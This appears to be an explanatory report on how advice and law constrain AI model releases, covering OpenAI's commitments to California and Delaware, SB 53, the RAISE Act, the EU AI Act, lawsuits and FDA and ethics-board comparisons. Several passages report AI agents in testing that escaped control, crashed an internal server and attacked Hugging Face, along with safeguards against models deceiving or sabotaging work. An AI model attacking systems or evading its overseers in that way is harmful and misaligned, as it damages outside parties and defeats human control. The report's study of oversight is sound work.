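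OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. An executive order of 2 June had given federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system under which companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The agencies were still designing it when the White House approached OpenAI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in its section on this system authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It does not rule out powers under other laws, such as the export controls used against Anthropic.

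OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting small at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' abilities. The company objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

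The stated concern was cybersecurity, but OpenAI cited no government test result as the basis for the request. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that the strongest model, Sol, could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol did not build a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold in its safety framework.

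Outside testing played a clearer part in ending the restriction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI ran more tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Late on 7 July, the company announced a general release for 9 July, which ended the preview after 13 days. Axios does not report what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed the model in response.

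Axios' source described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of officials approving individual customers, although both may be accurate in a narrow sense. OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but officials had just shown with Fable 5 how quickly they could take a model off the market. OpenAI said it agreed because doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay.

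The government's request almost certainly affected who got GPT-5.6 first. OpenAI said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach and that it was starting with a few partners because of the request. But in the same announcement, it also gave a safety reason for a phased release, saying that tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have released the model gradually anyway, though probably over a shorter period and without officials approving the customers.

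## Laws and agreements that give safety advice force

In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would keep the power to halt the release of a model. If OpenAI breaks this promise, a state can take it to court. Newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union give advisers much less power. They mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them, so advice has about as much legal force as those rules give it. American research-ethics rules go further, because an institution's leaders cannot approve a study that its review board has rejected.

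### What OpenAI promised two states

The states had leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general agreed not to object in exchange for 20 commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group.

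Four commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bear directly on launches:

- The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
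- When directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

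The first commitment lets the committee stop a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. Under the third, a director cannot lawfully vote to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost money, which is the most obvious argument against stopping it. But a director could still argue that a delay would hurt the mission, for example by letting a more careless competitor take the lead. Anthropic used a similar argument when it gave up its general promise to pause.

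Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had earlier declined to say whether it had ever used its power. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

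Kolter's quoted testimony is the best public evidence that one of OpenAI's safety bodies has affected release dates. He did not name the models in it or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot check whether the launches would have been late anyway. His remark about requests for information also matters because, if a launch has to wait for the committee's final review, the committee can delay it just by asking another question.

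### Who can enforce the promises

The California agreement applies only to OpenAI and the state's attorney general, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about it. A user, or a committee member OpenAI had ignored, would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. Delaware's attorney general obtained matching commitments and has a similar role. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

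An attorney general could sue over a broken promise, such as a missing annual report, or over directors' failure to do their duty. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the states could intervene if commercial reasons led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee not to stop a dangerous release. To prove this, a state would need to know what the members had considered, so the coalition wanted the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each important decision.

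The agreement gives California some ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and directors from one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give advance notice before it materially changes the SSC's authority. This notice requirement does not let the state refuse a change. But the agreement provides that the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so removing that power would risk a lawsuit.

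The arrangement has several weaknesses. As of September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors must ignore profits when they judge a model's safety but consider them in other company business. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds majority, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people overseeing safety a financial reason to favour speed.

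The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter either. A narrow reading could exclude a product such as erotic chat, despite Kolter's broad description of the committee's scope.

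### The September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain published an assessment of all 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI as follows:

| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The coalition found no definite breach. It could confirm only five commitments, largely because OpenAI keeps much of the relevant information private. One of the five was the SSC's power to halt releases, for which it cited Kolter's testimony. The assessment's signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Because of this, and because the coalition had opposed the restructuring, its findings in OpenAI's favor are more credible than its suspicions.

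Not For Private Gain thought the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face called into question OpenAI's compliance with the rule that directors may consider only the mission. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, after which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

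These decisions look careless in hindsight, but they do not show that any director put profits ahead of safety. The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier incidents. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, because the harm came from models OpenAI was still testing.

The coalition's complaint about resources was better founded. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, yet there was no public sign that the SSC's part-time members had any staff of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description omits the power of the nonprofit's committee to block the company's releases.

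OpenAI also had until around late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board and to publish its first annual report on its mission. The two directors it had added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A separate coalition has asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

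### What the new AI laws require

The agreements bind only OpenAI, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most powerful models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the rules. The law lets the company choose those practices and does not require an advisory body, with or without a veto.

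The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have given internal warnings great legal weight, because a company that ignored one would have found it harder to argue that the risk was reasonable. Lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor, which brought the law much closer to SB 53.

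The EU's rules are more specific about who does what. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must make a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing risk. They must also put an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. They must have qualified outsiders test a new model unless it is about as safe as an existing one or they cannot find suitable testers.

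| Law | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

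For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But under the EU code, a company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. An adviser who thinks those criteria are too lax cannot rely on the code to stop a launch that meets them.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, has described SB 53 as a very low floor. He told Fortune (2026) that a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The law still improves on voluntary promises, since companies that broke those risked little more than embarrassment. But a company may weaken its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

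### OpenAI's framework as an example

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's rules under the EU code. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) objects. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. If executives consider the objection, write down why they disagree and launch the model, they have probably complied with this commitment.

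If OpenAI instead skips the tests it promised to run before deployment, it breaks its own published rule, and California could seek a penalty. The law therefore protects the testing that gives advisers their evidence better than it protects their advice.

OpenAI could also remove the SAG from the framework. It would have to publish its reasons and present the change to the SSC "for oversight". The framework does not require the SSC's consent, although the committee's approval right under the 2025 agreements might cover the change.

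Not For Private Gain calls this document a "watered-down" version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The newer document leaves out the rule about halting work on Critical models, gives the SAG fewer explicit duties and applies less fully to models used inside the company. OpenAI might therefore be able to break the older rules without violating SB 53.

The newer framework is broader in other respects. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A court might therefore have to decide whether the rules about the SAG's role are enforceable under SB 53 or only background.

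### Protection for employees who object

Whistleblower law protects advisers from punishment but gives them no power over a launch. SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their officers and directors on it every quarter.

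The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Members of an outside council and most outside testers would not qualify. It also would not cover most of the disputes in the earlier cases, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who objected to erotic chat because it might make users dependent would have to rely on other employment laws.

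SB 53's whistleblower rules also do not cover disclosures to journalists, although the public learned about the review of Bard and the rushed tests of GPT-4o from unnamed sources who spoke to journalists. A state investigator can demand documents that a reporter cannot get, but may take months to act, while a reporter can publish a warning before the launch.

In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees and, under some conditions, people who go public, for example when the public faces imminent danger. These rules would suit an outside tester better than California's law does, but only if the tester reports a breach of EU law and not just a launch the tester considers unwise.

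### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own rules therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied any breach. It said its rules required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that their wording had been ambiguous.

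The watchdog replied that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. This standard is reasonable because a company that interprets its own vague rules can justify almost any launch. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the watchdog could not sue under that law.

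### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53 or the 2025 agreement. But the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so California can use a breach of another law to support its unfair competition claim.

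The older laws may fit the attack better. The agents were running on experimental models, while OpenAI's published framework mostly covers models it has released. The framework also covers some internal use, where a model might get around human oversight, but OpenAI could dispute whether that applied. The attack also fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as a catastrophe.

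California's case still depends partly on OpenAI's own policies and public statements. The state alleges that the company ignored its internal policies and misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

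The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. If true, this is hard to reconcile with the 2025 agreement, in which OpenAI agreed to give the attorney general timely information about its operations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that it was working to address its models' behaviour and that the lawsuit targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab".

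The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalty would be small:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a much larger sum. But the court orders California is seeking could matter more than the money. A judge who ordered OpenAI to stop unsafe testing would give its security staff a rule that executives could not change.

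Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had used the same competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages. One of the lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed the September assessment of OpenAI. Private groups can sue under this law, but they must first show that the conduct cost them money or property.

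### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

Drug regulation has a long public record of both advice and decisions, which AI governance lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the votes do not bind the agency.

The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 advisory committee votes, or 88%, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). The FDA approved new drugs 97% of the time when a committee supported them, but withheld approval only 67% of the time when a committee opposed them. Some of the later approvals may have followed new evidence from the manufacturer.

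An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found less agreement, with the FDA disagreeing with 22% of its committees' recommendations from meetings held from 2008 to 2015. In about three-quarters of those disagreements the agency was stricter than its advisers, which seems to conflict with the later finding that it often approved drugs they opposed. The two studies covered different years and may have classified outcomes differently, for example when the FDA first rejected a drug and later approved it.

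Neither figure measures influence, because the FDA's own scientists study the same trials as the committee, and the agency might have reached most of these decisions without a vote. The agency also usually chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

The FDA overrode its advisers on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020, none of the eleven voting members of an FDA committee agreed that the drug's main trial was good enough evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through a faster route that it had not asked the committee to consider, and three members resigned. Unlike Axon's drone, the drug went ahead, but the public could compare the vote with the decision because the FDA had held the meeting in public.

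The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisory committees may not carry over to AI, mainly because the FDA does not sell the drugs. It can follow a committee's advice without losing revenue, whereas an AI company that follows its advisers may lose customers to a competitor. A drug's manufacturer also has to supply trial results before it can sell the drug, so delay is the default, while an AI company can usually launch unless somebody stops it. AI companies could more easily copy the FDA's open meetings. If OpenAI published the SAG's recommendation before each major launch, outsiders could calculate within a few years how often the company follows the group's advice.

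### Ethics boards that can stop a study

American rules for research on people give reviewers a veto. Under the Common Rule, which covers most federally funded research of this kind, an institutional review board must approve a study before it begins. Officials at the university or hospital can reject a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by a board. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

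A similar rule for AI would have changed several earlier cases. Executives could not have released Bard after an unfavourable review, though they could still have cancelled it after a favourable one. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India would have been a legal violation instead of a missed step that the reviewers excused afterwards.

The rule also requires the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members cannot review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. OpenAI's SAG would not qualify because all its members are OpenAI staff.

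The veto is effective because federal funding is at stake. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the government temporarily suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Most AI companies do not depend on federal research grants, so an AI rule would need a different penalty of similar severity, such as a ban on selling the model.

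The Johns Hopkins board had approved the asthma study, which shows that a board with a veto can still judge badly. Companies can also look for a lenient board. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a surgical gel and sent a fake study of it to several commercial boards. One approved it, although others had rejected it. An AI company that could choose and pay its own reviewers might also look for lenient ones.

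The system may also fit AI poorly because a board judges a written plan for a limited number of participants, who can usually refuse to take part. A model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and it may harm people who never used it, as happened at Hugging Face. Under the Common Rule, boards are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Those effects would be the main reason to review a model that could help its users attack computer systems.
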